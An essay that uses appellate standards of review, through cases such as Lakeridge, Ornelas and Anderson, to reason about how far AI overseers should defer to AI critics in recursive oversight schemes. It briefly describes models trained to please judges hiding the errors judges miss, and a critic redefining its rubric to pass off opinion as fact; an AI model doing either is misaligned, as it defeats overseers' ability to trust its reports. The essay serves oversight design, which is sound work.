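# How much AI overseers should defer to AI critics: lessons from appellate review

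## Appeals courts and chains of AI oversight

An appeals court reviews a lower court's decisions using a transcript of testimony that the lower court heard in person. Because appeals judges see less of the case, they follow standards of review, which are rules about how wrong a decision must look before they may overturn it. They often let a decision stand even though they might have decided otherwise, which lawyers call deference.

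People who supervise AI systems have begun to face a similar choice. An AI system, called the worker model, does a piece of work, and another AI model, the critic, reports flaws in it. An overseer, either a model or a person, decides whether to act on the critique, usually after seeing much less of the work than the critic saw. Recursive oversight consists of several such levels, each judging the output of the level below. How far the overseer should defer to the critic is an open question, and appeals judges have long dealt with their own version of it.

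### Three levels of court

The U.S. federal courts are a convenient example because they publish both their rules and their caseload. According to the U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, 94 district courts hold trials, 13 courts of appeals sit above them, and the Supreme Court is at the top.

A trial court decides what happened and applies the law to it, a process described in *The Federal Court System in the United States* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2016). Witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath, and the judge makes sure the questioning follows the rules of evidence. If there is a jury, the judge tells the jurors what the law is and which facts they have to decide. Otherwise, the judge decides both the facts and the law. A conclusion about what happened, such as that a driver ran a red light, is called a finding. American courts leave the two opposing sides to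 gather the evidence, on the theory that the contest between them will bring out the truth, while judges in some other countries investigate cases themselves.

The losing side may then appeal, though the government may not appeal a not-guilty verdict in a criminal case. Three judges usually decide the appeal. They hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, and the appealing side must show that the trial court made a legal error that affected the outcome. The judges can also overturn a finding of fact, but typically only if it is "clearly erroneous", which is one of several standards of review.

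Appeals judges work from the trial court record, so they can read everything a witness said in court but cannot watch the witness testify. Under the federal rule, which the law firm Robins Kaplan quotes, the record consists of the papers and exhibits filed in the trial court, the transcript, and a certified copy of the docket entries, which are the trial court's log of the case. The firm explains that allowing new evidence on appeal would let litigants "move the goalposts".

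Each side also submits a written argument, or brief, and may get a short hearing. The Tenth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, usually allows 15 minutes a side, at its discretion, and rarely grants hearings to people without lawyers, according to its guide *Motions, Arguments & Decision*. People without lawyers filed half of the 41,824 federal appeals in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). If other circuits follow the Tenth's practice, a large share of appeals are decided without a hearing.

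When the record lacks a fact that the appeals judges need, they remand the case rather than find the fact themselves. This means they send the case back to the trial court, which can hear the missing evidence.

Unlike the federal appeals courts, the Supreme Court chooses most of its cases. Four of the nine justices must agree to take one. Under Rule 10 of the *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), they look for compelling reasons, such as two appeals courts reading the same law in conflicting ways. They rarely take a case to correct a factual error or the misapplication of a correctly stated legal rule. In the term that began in October 2024, the Court received 3,856 filings and heard argument in 73 cases, roughly one for every 53 filings. In the twelve months to September 2025, the district courts received 303,563 civil cases and 79,029 criminal defendant filings. District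 courts make nearly all of the federal courts' decisions about facts.

### Why human supervisors need help

Software shows the strain on human supervision most clearly, because programmers already checked one another's work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI, the mean number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

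Human attention has not kept pace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate held at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI, but was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, though this is weaker evidence because cleaner code could also draw fewer comments.

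*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those who answered the relevant question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This suggests that adding an AI reviewer still leaves plenty for people to do, though it doesn't show that the tools fail, because the most overloaded developers may be the ones who turn to them.

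AI agents take long chains of actions on their own, so people can't read everything they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible and instead recommends human decisions at chosen points. It bases the choice of points on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and includes AI-assisted oversight among the tools for the remaining actions.

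More reviewing time would not solve the whole problem, because some work is hard to judge however long a reviewer spends on it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. Its main example is AI safety research, where someone has to decide what a set of laboratory tests implies about a system's behaviour in the world. Training a model to produce work that human judges approve of can make this worse, because it tends to remove the mistakes judges notice and leave those they are least likely to catch. This argument does not establish how many mistakes will remain.

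### What a critic does

Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its critic receives a task and a model's answer, and returns a list of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a permitted folder. The model's solution checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. The critic flagged this check as insecure because a user could get past it with a similarly named folder or other tricks.

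AI critics are attractive because human critiques take a long time to write. When McAleese and colleagues asked human contractors to write critiques, the contractors took around fifty minutes per example, despite reporting a median of five years' experience with the programming language. But AI critics also report bugs that do not exist, so someone has to decide whether to believe them.

### Oversight in several levels

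An AI's critique may be as hard for a person to check as the work it criticises. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described this regress, in which an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, the argument that it is flawed may have a flaw of its own, and so on. The paper proposed a debate in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, each trying to win, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. If the material is too big to show to the judge, the agents reveal small parts of it, so the judge may rule on a long document after reading a few passages. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for debate is still mainly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making AI agents reliable.

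*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns what a user wants from the user's feedback, then scores an AI agent's behaviour accordingly. In the recursive version, the user trains a simple agent this way, uses it to help judge a more capable agent, and then uses that agent to help judge the next. Someone training an agent to write novels, for example, could rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. With each round, the user's input becomes coarser and the assistants fill in more of the detail. The paper left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent.

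Critique of critique is more recent. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which a critic compares two answers to a question and gives its own verdict with reasons. A higher critic then compares two such critiques, and a still higher one can compare two of the resulting critiques. The hypothesis is that each level is easier than the one below, because the critiques being compared have already picked out the steps that matter.

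Wen and colleagues let the higher critics see the question, both answers and all the earlier critiques, so critics higher in the chain do not necessarily see less. The person at the top does see less in debates over large documents, and in recursive reward modelling as the user leaves more of the detail to assistants, because the full material is more than that person can take in. These two cases resemble the conditions under which appeals judges work.

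Debate and recursive reward modelling began as ways to train AI systems. The same levels of oversight can also check finished work before anyone uses it, which is closer to how courts rule on past events. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either method will be enough for safety research, because neither has a good way to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors tend to occur together.

### The comparison, and a case to try it on

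These papers use companies as their human parallel. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a hypothetical firm in which each manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only the people who report to them. Wen and colleagues likewise describe managers who judge their subordinates' assessments rather than the details. A court system has a similar hierarchy, but unlike most companies, it has written rules for when the upper level accepts a lower level's conclusion and when it decides afresh.

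The comparison between AI oversight and the courts is an inference from how the two systems are built, and none of these papers makes it. The critic corresponds to the trial court because it examines the work directly and makes findings about it. The overseer corresponds to the appeals court because it reviews a record, made up of the critique and any extracts attached to it, and can remand by telling the critic to look again. The human at the top corresponds to the supreme court, with time for only a few matters and good reason to use it on questions of principle.

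The comparison between trial courts and AI critics is imperfect. A trial judge hears two opposing sides, while a critic gathers the evidence and draws the conclusion by itself, much like investigating judges in some other countries. An appeals court receives a transcript of everything the witnesses said, but an overseer may get only a few extracts. And if a critic overlooks a flaw, it makes no finding for the overseer to review. It is a separate question whether a critic has earned the kind of trust that appeals judges place in a trial court. Later sections test the comparison on these and other points.

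An invented case will make the test concrete. A company has a program that handles its payments, and a worker model has made a change to it. Before the release, a critic examines the changed program and reports three things:

1. The refund function never checks the user's role.
2. The specification requires such a check.
3. The flaw is serious enough to block the release.

A user's role is the category that the program assigns to each person who logs in, such as customer, support clerk or manager. A role check stops people from doing things reserved for other roles. The critic sees the program and its specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. The overseer sees the critique and the forty lines of code it cites, and the human sees a one-paragraph summary.

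If the overseer dismisses a correct report, the company may release a program that lets any customer issue a refund, while believing a mistaken one delays the release as engineers look for a flaw that does not exist. Reading the forty lines carefully may not show the overseer whether the report is correct, because programs often check a user's role in one place and carry out the action in another. A check that runs before the refund function starts could be anywhere in the code that the overseer has not seen.

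## Questions of fact, questions of law and questions that mix the two

The critic's three claims about the payments program need different kinds of checking. One is about what the code does, one is about what the specification means, and one is about how much the flaw matters. Appeals judges would separate these questions and review each by its own standard rather than accept or reject all three claims together.

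Lawyers sort the questions in a case into three kinds. A question of fact is about what happened, such as how fast a driver was going. A question of law is about what a rule means, such as whether the word "vehicle" in a traffic statute covers bicycles. A mixed question is about whether the facts satisfy the rule, such as whether driving at that speed in fog was careless. Appeals judges generally defer to the trial court on facts and decide questions of law afresh, which lawyers call de novo review.

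Courts have had more trouble with mixed questions. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026), the federal appeals judge Jon O. Newman traces the phrase back to an 1807 opinion and finds more than 10,000 opinions that use it. Some courts have decided mixed questions afresh, and others have deferred. Some have reviewed the factual and legal parts separately, or deferred only when the factual part predominates. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this last approach in 2018, in a bankruptcy case.

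### A $2.76 million debt sold for $5,000

The U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) involved all three kinds of question. Lakeridge, a company owned solely by MBP Equity Partners, owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and MBP another $2.76 million. In 2011 it filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which allows a company to reorganise under a court-approved plan. Both creditors would have lost out under Lakeridge's plan, and U.S. Bank refused to agree to it.

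A court can approve a plan over one creditor's objection, but only if another class of creditors who stand to lose from it has agreed. The agreement of an "insider" does not count. Under the bankruptcy statute, insiders include a company's directors, its officers and anyone in control of it. MBP owned Lakeridge, so MBP's agreement did not count.

Kathleen Bartlett, who sat on MBP's board and was an officer of Lakeridge, then offered MBP's claim to a retired surgeon named Robert Rabkin. He paid $5,000 for it, less than a fifth of a cent for each dollar owed, and agreed to the plan. U.S. Bank objected that Rabkin was an insider too, because he and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship.

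Romantic partners are not on the statute's list, but courts have long read the word "includes" before the list as leaving room for others. To decide whether Rabkin was one of them, the bankruptcy judge had to answer a question of each kind.

The question of law was what test to use for unlisted insiders. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, required that the person's relationship with the company be about as close as a listed insider's. It also required that the deal be at less than arm's length, meaning the two sides did not deal with each other as strangers would. Appeals judges give no deference to a lower court's choice of test.

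The questions of fact were about who did what, when, where, how and why. Bartlett and Rabkin both testified that their relationship was romantic. The judge found that they lived in separate homes and managed their finances independently, and that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment after adequate research. Appeals judges review such findings for clear error, so they overturn one only when firmly convinced it is mistaken.

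The mixed question was whether these facts made Rabkin an insider under the test. The bankruptcy judge decided they did not, and the Ninth Circuit deferred to that conclusion. U.S. Bank argued that the Ninth Circuit should have decided the question afresh, because judges have to develop the law when they apply such a general test. Lakeridge replied that the answer depended on the details of the case, which the bankruptcy judge knew best.

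The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Lakeridge. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that how closely an appeals court should review a mixed question depends on whether answering it is mainly legal or mainly factual work. Appeals courts should usually decide the question afresh if answering it requires spelling out what a broad legal standard means, and should usually defer to the lower court if it requires immersion in the facts of one case.

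Kagan determined which sort of question this was by narrowing what sounds like a legal matter, whether Rabkin was an insider. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the answer depended on whether the sale was at arm's length, meaning whether Rabkin and MBP had dealt with each other as strangers would. That left almost no law to work out, so the judge who had heard the witnesses was in the best position to answer.

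In such cases, appeals judges would still decide a legal point afresh if the bankruptcy judge had misunderstood what "arm's length" meant or devised a new test with several factors. Earlier in the same case, the bankruptcy judge had barred Rabkin from voting on a different ground: that anyone who buys an insider's claim becomes an insider. The first appellate panel rejected that rule as a matter of law but upheld the factual finding that Rabkin was not an insider through his own relationships.

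### How the choice of test changes the review

The justices had declined to consider whether the Ninth Circuit's test was the right one. In a concurring opinion joined by three other justices, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that leaving this question open could undo the ruling. If the standard of review depends on the amount of legal work, and the test determines that amount, then a different test could bring a different standard.

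She had doubts about the Ninth Circuit's test. A company director remains an insider even if a particular deal with the company was at arm's length. Under the test, an unlisted person who is just as close to the company stops being an insider once a judge finds that the deal was at arm's length. Even a romantic partner who behaves in most respects like a spouse could lose insider status this way.

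One alternative was to compare the person with the listed insiders and ignore the deal. Sotomayor assumed for the sake of argument that this comparison would be mainly legal, so appeals judges would make it afresh. She thought Rabkin might well count as an insider under this test, because he and Bartlett were a couple, he knew that the company was bankrupt, and she had offered the claim to nobody else. A different court would then have had the final say and might have reached the opposite result on the same facts.

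Deference also left in place a conclusion that may have been wrong. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that there was some room for doubt about the bankruptcy judge's conclusion, since MBP's failure to look for other buyers could be a strong sign that the sale was not at arm's length. One of the three Ninth Circuit judges would have overturned the conclusion even under clear-error review. The Supreme Court let it stand because it had agreed to decide only how closely to review the conclusion, not whether it was right.

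### A loose panel in Milwaukee

Some mixed questions seem just as factual as the one about strangers, but appeals judges decide them afresh. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ornelas et al. v. United States* (1996) is the standard example. In December 1992, a Milwaukee detective noticed an old two-door Oldsmobile with California plates in a motel car park. Drug couriers liked such cars because they had good hiding places, and police considered California a source of drugs. Two men had checked in at 4 a.m. without a reservation. The names of the car's owner and one guest appeared in a federal database of known and suspected traffickers.

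Officers stopped the men as they got into the car, and the men agreed to a search. A deputy who had searched about 2,000 cars for drugs noticed a loose panel above an armrest. He removed the panel and found two kilograms of cocaine.

The men argued that the search was illegal. The officers needed "reasonable suspicion" to stop them, and to look behind the panel they needed "probable cause", a stronger ground for expecting to find drugs. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed the facts. The remaining question was whether those facts were enough, which is a mixed question of fact and law.

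Eight of the nine justices held that appeals judges should decide afresh whether the facts amount to probable cause. If they deferred, two trial judges could draw opposite conclusions from the same facts and both rulings would stand. The justices also thought that phrases like "probable cause" get their meaning only as courts apply them, so appeals judges must apply them to keep control of the law. Consistent rulings would also help police officers know beforehand whether a search is legal.

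These reasons concern the answer's effect on other people much more than which court knows the case better. In *Lakeridge*, the justices accepted constitutional questions as an exception to their general rule, noting that appeals courts often decide them afresh even when the work is mainly factual. Judge Newman suggests that the need for a clear rule may explain the choice of standard in other cases too. Courts want definite rules for police searches, but they may think it impractical to write one for every way a careless person could hurt somebody. He thinks this pattern needs more study.

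The majority in *Ornelas* still wanted appeals judges to respect local knowledge by reviewing findings about what happened only for clear error and giving "due weight" to what local judges and officers inferred from those facts. For example, a Californian at a motel beside a cross-country highway in summer could be an ordinary tourist. A tourist passing through was much less likely in Milwaukee in December, with Lake Michigan blocking the way east. A loose car panel might look like wear and tear to most people but suspicious to an officer who had searched 2,000 cars.

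Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He listed ten facts that the appeals court might consider, including the month, the hour of check-in and one suspect's shaking, and argued that a ruling on that combination would be useless in any case that lacked one of them. He also thought the majority had contradicted itself, because a judge who decides a question afresh gives the earlier answer no weight.

A reviewer can partly avoid the alleged contradiction by accepting that a loose panel suggests tampering and still deciding independently whether all the evidence adds up to probable cause. But in the trial judge's view, the panel was the fact that turned suspicion into probable cause, so deferring on what it suggested comes close to deferring on the final answer. Fresh review of a conclusion adds little when the conclusion depends mostly on one inference that the reviewer has already accepted.

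### Separating out the legal error

Canadian courts put less emphasis on choosing a single standard for the whole mixed question. Their leading case, *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), arose from an accident on a rural road that had no warning signs. The trial judge found negligence, but a court of appeal overturned the finding. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that a trial judge's view deserves respect because someone who has spent days, weeks or months on a case may understand it far better than appeals judges, who see a narrower version, often distorted by the losing side's choice of which rulings to attack.

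Rowe, Topan and colleagues explain in *The Appellate Function and Standards of Review* that, in Canadian law, mixed questions lie on a spectrum between fact and law. In a civil case, appeals judges defer to the trial judge's application of a legal test unless they can separate out, or "extricate", an error of law. Such errors include using the wrong principle, leaving out a required part of the test, and failing to consider a relevant factor.

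The losing side may argue that the judge changed the test while applying it, which raises a question of law. Or it may accept that the judge used the right test but argue that the result should have been different, in which case appeals judges usually defer. The two arguments can be hard to tell apart, because a judge who gives one factor almost no weight has arguably removed it from the test.

In criminal cases, however, Canadian appeals judges decide afresh whether the facts meet the legal test, which Rowe and colleagues connect with the importance of not convicting an innocent person. The question can have the same structure in a civil case, so the harm that a mistake would do is what justifies closer review.

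### Whether law and fact really differ

Recent American rulings have kept the *Lakeridge* approach but made the labels look less natural. Judge Newman describes *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), a case about whether deporting a man would cause "extreme hardship" to his son. The Supreme Court called this mixed question a "question of law", even though answering it required close attention to the facts. The label mattered because the statute let courts review questions of law but not certain other decisions. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the Court repeated the *Lakeridge* rule and said that deference is usually right when the lower tribunal has had to weigh evidence and judge credibility.

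In *Urias-Orellana et al. v. Bondi, Attorney General* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court then required appeals courts to defer to the immigration agency on a mixed question. A man from El Salvador sought asylum with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, and that men had threatened him and demanded money after each of several moves within El Salvador. The immigration judge believed him but concluded that his experiences did not amount to "persecution" under the statute.

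The justices unanimously rejected the family's argument that appeals judges should decide afresh whether undisputed facts meet a legal standard. Under the statute, "findings of fact" are conclusive unless any reasonable decision-maker would have to conclude otherwise. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the Court had deferred on the entire persecution question in 1992, and that Congress had later written that approach into the statute. She added that *Wilkinson* was no guide because it was about whether courts could review a decision at all. So within one immigration statute, applying a standard to settled facts counts as a question of law when courts decide whether they can review a decision, but gets the deference due to findings of fact when they review it.

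This fits an objection that the legal scholars Pardo and Allen make in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*. They deny that questions of law and questions of fact differ in their nature, in how people come to know the answers, or as a matter of analysis. Someone might agree because it is also a fact about the world that a legislature passed certain words and that courts have read them in a certain way.

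On their account, the labels show who gets to decide, and the reasons for the choice are practical: the division of work between judges and juries, the conventional meaning of "law" and "fact", and whether the matter has general importance or is specific and local.

Judges have conceded much of this. Judge Newman quotes a 1985 Supreme Court opinion that called the choice of label "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". The same opinion gives the usual defence, that courts assign a question to whichever judge is better placed to answer it. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* of the *Lakeridge* decision likewise describes Kagan's reasoning as a matter of efficient judicial administration. *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, a response to a related article by Allen and Pardo, partly accepts their critique.

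The defence works, but it means that calling a question one of fact cannot by itself justify deference. If "fact" only means "something the trial court decides", that justification is circular. The reason to defer has to be that the trial court has a better view of the evidence, or that the answer has limited effect on other cases. One of these reasons can favour deference when the other does not. In *Ornelas*, the trial judge knew the local conditions better, but the appeals judges were better placed to keep the rules consistent.

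### Sorting the critic's claims

Courts developed these categories for trials, so applying them to AI critiques is an inference. AI oversight has no juries and no settled legal usage. The practical considerations that carry over are who can see the relevant evidence and how many later decisions the answer will affect.

The claim that the refund function never checks the user's role is factual. Anyone with the code could settle it without knowing what the company wants the program to do. If the forty lines contain the whole function, the overseer can see for itself that they include no check. The wider claim, that nothing earlier in the program checks the role either, depends on code that only the critic has seen.

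That wider claim is an inference, like the deputy's conclusion about the loose panel. The critic may have followed every path through the code that leads to a refund, or it may have guessed from how such programs usually look. The overseer has far more reason to defer if the critic followed the paths, so the critic should state in its critique what it examined.

The claim that the specification requires a role check corresponds to a question of law. Suppose the specification reads "only authorised staff may issue refunds". The critic takes this to mean that the program must check each user's role. An engineer might reply that the company already meets the requirement, because only computers in the support office can reach the refund page. The chosen reading will also apply to every other function that issues refunds, so a mistake would affect them too.

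The critic has no special advantage in interpreting that sentence, which is a reason for the overseer to decide its meaning afresh. But the overseer has not seen the specification, whereas appeals judges can always look up the statute. Someone would have to send the overseer the sentence and any definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document, which is usually much less material than the whole program.

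Whether the flaw is serious enough to block the release is a mixed question, and the company's release rule determines how much of it is factual. If the rule blocks any flaw that lets a customer take money without approval, the main question left is whether a customer can reach the refund function, which is a question of fact. If the rule blocks "unacceptable" flaws, the critic would have to work out how much risk the company should accept. Its answer could set the pattern for later releases, so the overseer should decide that part without deferring to the critic.

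The Canadian approach is useful here because the overseer can spot some errors without seeing any code. If the critic writes that the flaw is serious because every missing check is serious, it has replaced the company's rule with its own, and the overseer can reject that reasoning immediately. But fresh review of seriousness doesn't protect against a false finding that a check is missing. If a role check does exist elsewhere in the program, the overseer could apply the release rule perfectly and still delay the release unnecessarily.

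### When a critic calls an answer misleading

Some critiques raise several kinds of question in a few words. Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant where to keep emergency savings. The assistant recommends an account that pays 5% interest without mentioning that the rate drops to 1% after three months. A critic reports, "This answer is misleading."

The report depends on a fact about the account, an interpretation of the word "misleading", and a judgement that the answer fits that interpretation. An overseer who disagrees may be disagreeing with any of these. How much of the work is factual depends on the rubric, meaning the written criteria for judging answers. Three possible rubrics show the range:

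| Rubric | What the critic still has to work out | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| An answer must not mislead. | Whether an omission can mislead, which readers matter, and how large a false impression has to be | Mixed, mainly interpretation |
| An answer misleads if a typical customer would come away with a false belief about costs or returns. | What a typical customer would conclude from the answer | Mixed, mainly factual |
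| An answer misleads if it gives an interest rate but omits a scheduled change to it. | Whether a change is due and whether the answer mentions it | Almost entirely factual |

With the broadest rubric, the critic has to develop the standard while applying it, and its view of omissions would affect thousands of later answers. The overseer therefore has a strong reason to decide afresh, as the justices did with probable cause.

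The rubric about a typical customer resembles the test about dealing as strangers, but the reason for deferring in *Lakeridge* doesn't apply here. The bankruptcy judge had heard Bartlett and Rabkin testify, whereas the critic has not watched any customers read the answer. The critic and the overseer have the same text, and both are guessing how customers would understand it. Even though the question is mainly factual, the overseer has no reason to defer unless the critic has evidence that the overseer lacks, such as a survey of what customers understood.

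Under the narrowest rubric, the overseer can check for itself whether the answer mentions a change in the rate. It needs the critic only to quote the terms of the account.

Narrowing the rubric makes critiques easier to check, but it moves the difficult judgement to whoever writes the rubric. An answer that gives the full interest schedule but hides a monthly fee would pass the narrowest rubric. Sotomayor's warning applies here too, since carefully checking an answer against a rubric achieves little if the rubric is wrong.

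A critic that could choose its own rubric could present disputable opinions as findings of fact. For example, it could define "misleading" to suit its conclusion and then report, accurately, that the answer met the definition. Under Kagan's opinion, appeals judges decide afresh when a trial judge devises a new test, which guards against the equivalent move in court. To guard against it in a critic, an overseer could require the critic to quote the rubric it used, then compare the wording with the official version.

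## Degrees of deference and the reasons for them

Once appeals judges have classified a question, they apply the standard of review that goes with it. American judges mainly use four:

| Standard | Usual subject | What the reviewer asks | What justifies reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | A trial court's reading of the law | What is the right answer? | The reviewer reaches a different answer |
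| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | Does all the evidence leave me firmly convinced that this finding is mistaken? | A firm conviction that it is |
| Substantial evidence | A government agency's findings of fact | Could a reasonable person have made this finding on this evidence? | No reasonable person could have |
| Abuse of discretion | Choices that the law leaves to the lower court, such as whether to extend a deadline | Is this choice within the acceptable range? | The choice is outside the range or follows a wrong principle |

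Suppose an appeals judge reads the whole record and thinks a finding is probably wrong, though reasonable people could disagree. Under fresh review, she would overturn it. Under clear-error review, she would let it stand because she is not firmly convinced that it is wrong. If she were firmly convinced, she could overturn a trial judge's finding, but she would have to uphold an agency's finding if a reasonable person could have made it.

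Abuse of discretion does not fit this scale well because it covers choices with more than one acceptable answer. Two judges could set different deadlines for the same filing without either being wrong. Oldfather's *Universal De Novo Review* describes the reviewer's job as checking that the ruling falls within "some zone of permissibility".

Fresh review is also less drastic than it sounds. As Oldfather explains, the appeals judges still consider the lower court's reasoning and follow precedent.

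### A hiring dispute in Bessemer City

The leading case on clear-error review is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). In 1975, the city sought a recreation director. Eight people applied, and a committee of four men and one woman interviewed them. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman who applied. All four men voted for Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old with a new degree in physical education. The woman on the committee, its chair Auddie Boone, voted for Anderson.

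Anderson sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge heard her, Kincaid and all five committee members over two days, and made three important findings:

1. Anderson was better qualified. The job covered more than athletics, and she had run recreation at a hospital, handled money, and knew music, dance and crafts.
2. The committee had seriously questioned only Anderson about whether her spouse approved.
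3. The men were biased against hiring a woman. One testified that the job would have been "real hard" for a woman, and another had invited only men to apply.

The men said that they chose Kincaid because of his degree, but their original favourite was a man who didn't have a degree. The judge concluded that the city had rejected Anderson because of her sex, and awarded her $30,397 in back pay.

The Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, read the same record and rejected all three findings. It thought the director's basic duty was to run an athletics programme, which made Kincaid the better candidate. It also took a remark that Boone remembered making to Kincaid, "and your new bride won't mind", as proof that the committee had questioned at least one man about his spouse. The trial judge had heard Boone describe the remark and decided it was facetious, made out of annoyance that only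 Anderson had faced the question.

All nine justices voted to reverse the Fourth Circuit. Justice Byron White wrote that both views of the candidates were plausible, and that he would not have called either clearly erroneous if a trial judge had adopted it. The Fourth Circuit had in effect weighed the evidence afresh and chosen the view it preferred. It should have asked whether the trial judge's view was clearly wrong, and a choice between two permissible views cannot be clearly wrong. Nobody could tell from the paper record whether the trial judge had understood Boone's remark correctly, but her tone of voice might have made its meaning clear.

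The finding about qualifications depended little on tone of voice. The evidence about the candidates' backgrounds was essentially undisputed, and the appeals judges could read it as well as the trial judge. White held that they still had to defer, even on findings that rest entirely on documents. Some appeals courts had been reviewing document-based findings afresh, but he saw no exception for such findings in the wording of the federal rule. Justice Harry Blackmun did not join this part. He thought White might be right, but the record contained far more than documents, so he preferred to wait for a case that raised the question.

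Justice Lewis Powell had a different concern, that readers would take the ruling as criticism of the Fourth Circuit for carefully reviewing the entire record. He feared that overburdened appeals courts might then recite the clear-error rule without reading the record. Powell thought one could easily agree with the Fourth Circuit that the trial judge had made a mistake, since the case depended on scraps of conversation that witnesses were recalling years later. He voted with the other justices because the facts could fairly support either side.

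Powell's point follows from the test. A reviewer must be firmly convinced of a mistake "on the entire evidence", and one who has not read the evidence cannot know whether it would be convincing. Deference on facts therefore makes a reviewer less ready to overturn a finding, but the reviewer must still read the record. The Fourth Circuit ended the dispute soon afterwards, ten years after the interviews, by affirming the trial judge's decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985).

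### Which reasons for deference apply to an AI critic

White gave several reasons for deferring to trial courts on facts. Each depends on a different assumption about those courts, so some may hold for an AI critic while others fail. Applying them to AI is again an inference.

The most familiar reason for deferring to a trial judge is that only the trial judge sees and hears the witnesses. This reason was already losing force in courts before anyone thought of applying it to AI. Elias (2010), then New Zealand's chief justice, argued in the speech *A painful and uncongenial obligation* that deference grew out of poor records. Within living memory, the only record of some trials was the judge's notebook. Appeals judges can now check findings against a full transcript, and if a witness's manner matters, they may be able to watch it on video.

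Elias also doubted that watching witnesses helps much. She cited the English judge Lord Bingham, who thought that relying on a witness's manner usually means noticing "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm". The consistency and plausibility of a witness's story may be a better guide, and a reader can judge both from a transcript. Cases also increasingly depend on emails, bank records and camera footage, and appeals judges can draw inferences from these as well as trial judges can.

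Her argument is even stronger for a critic whose evidence is all text. Unlike a court transcript, which omits a witness's tone of voice, a copy of a program is complete. If the critic runs the program, it can save a log of the results. The critic therefore gains no advantage from seeing the evidence first-hand, as long as the overseer gets the same material.

The critic may still have the advantage of having worked through the whole program. Elias accepted that trial judges have a similar advantage, because they see the whole case develop in sequence and have time to reflect, but she thought appeals judges should therefore make more effort rather than defer. That advice helps only an overseer that could understand the program if it spent longer on it.

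In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the clear-error test also covers findings that rest on documents, but that the presumption in the trial judge's favour is weaker for them than for findings based on oral testimony. The presumption is stronger when the judge has spent weeks or months on a case. This is compatible with *Anderson*, because a reviewer needs a firm conviction in both cases but may reach one more easily when the written record contains everything the trial judge saw.

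White's next reason was that finding facts is a trial judge's main job, and experience at it brings expertise. Courts presume this expertise, but an AI developer can measure a critic's by planting known bugs in programs, then counting how many the critic finds and how many of its reports are false. A good result justifies deference on the kinds of bug tested, but gives less reason to defer on other kinds.

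Skill matters more in AI oversight than in court because the gap can be much larger. Trial judges and appeals judges have similar training, while an overseer may be far less capable than the critic. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, the critic is right 90% of the time and the overseer 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree in two situations:

- The critic is right and the overseer wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
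- The overseer is right and the critic wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

When the overseer and the critic disagree, the critic is right 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%, of the time. An overseer that always preferred its own answer would cut accuracy from 90% to 70%. If both were right 90% of the time, a third party could not tell from a disagreement which of them was right.

The clear-error test is also less reliable when the overseer is weak, because it depends on the overseer's firm conviction that a finding is wrong. A weak overseer may be certain that a correct finding is wrong, or may not notice that a false one is. White mentioned some warning signs that would suit such an overseer better. Even when a trial judge has chosen to believe a witness, an appeals court may find clear error if a document contradicts the witness's story or the story contradicts itself. Similarly, an overseer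 that cannot tell whether a program is secure may still be able to check that a line the critic quotes exists, or that two parts of the critique agree. A critic could pass these checks and still be wrong, so its skill must also be measured.

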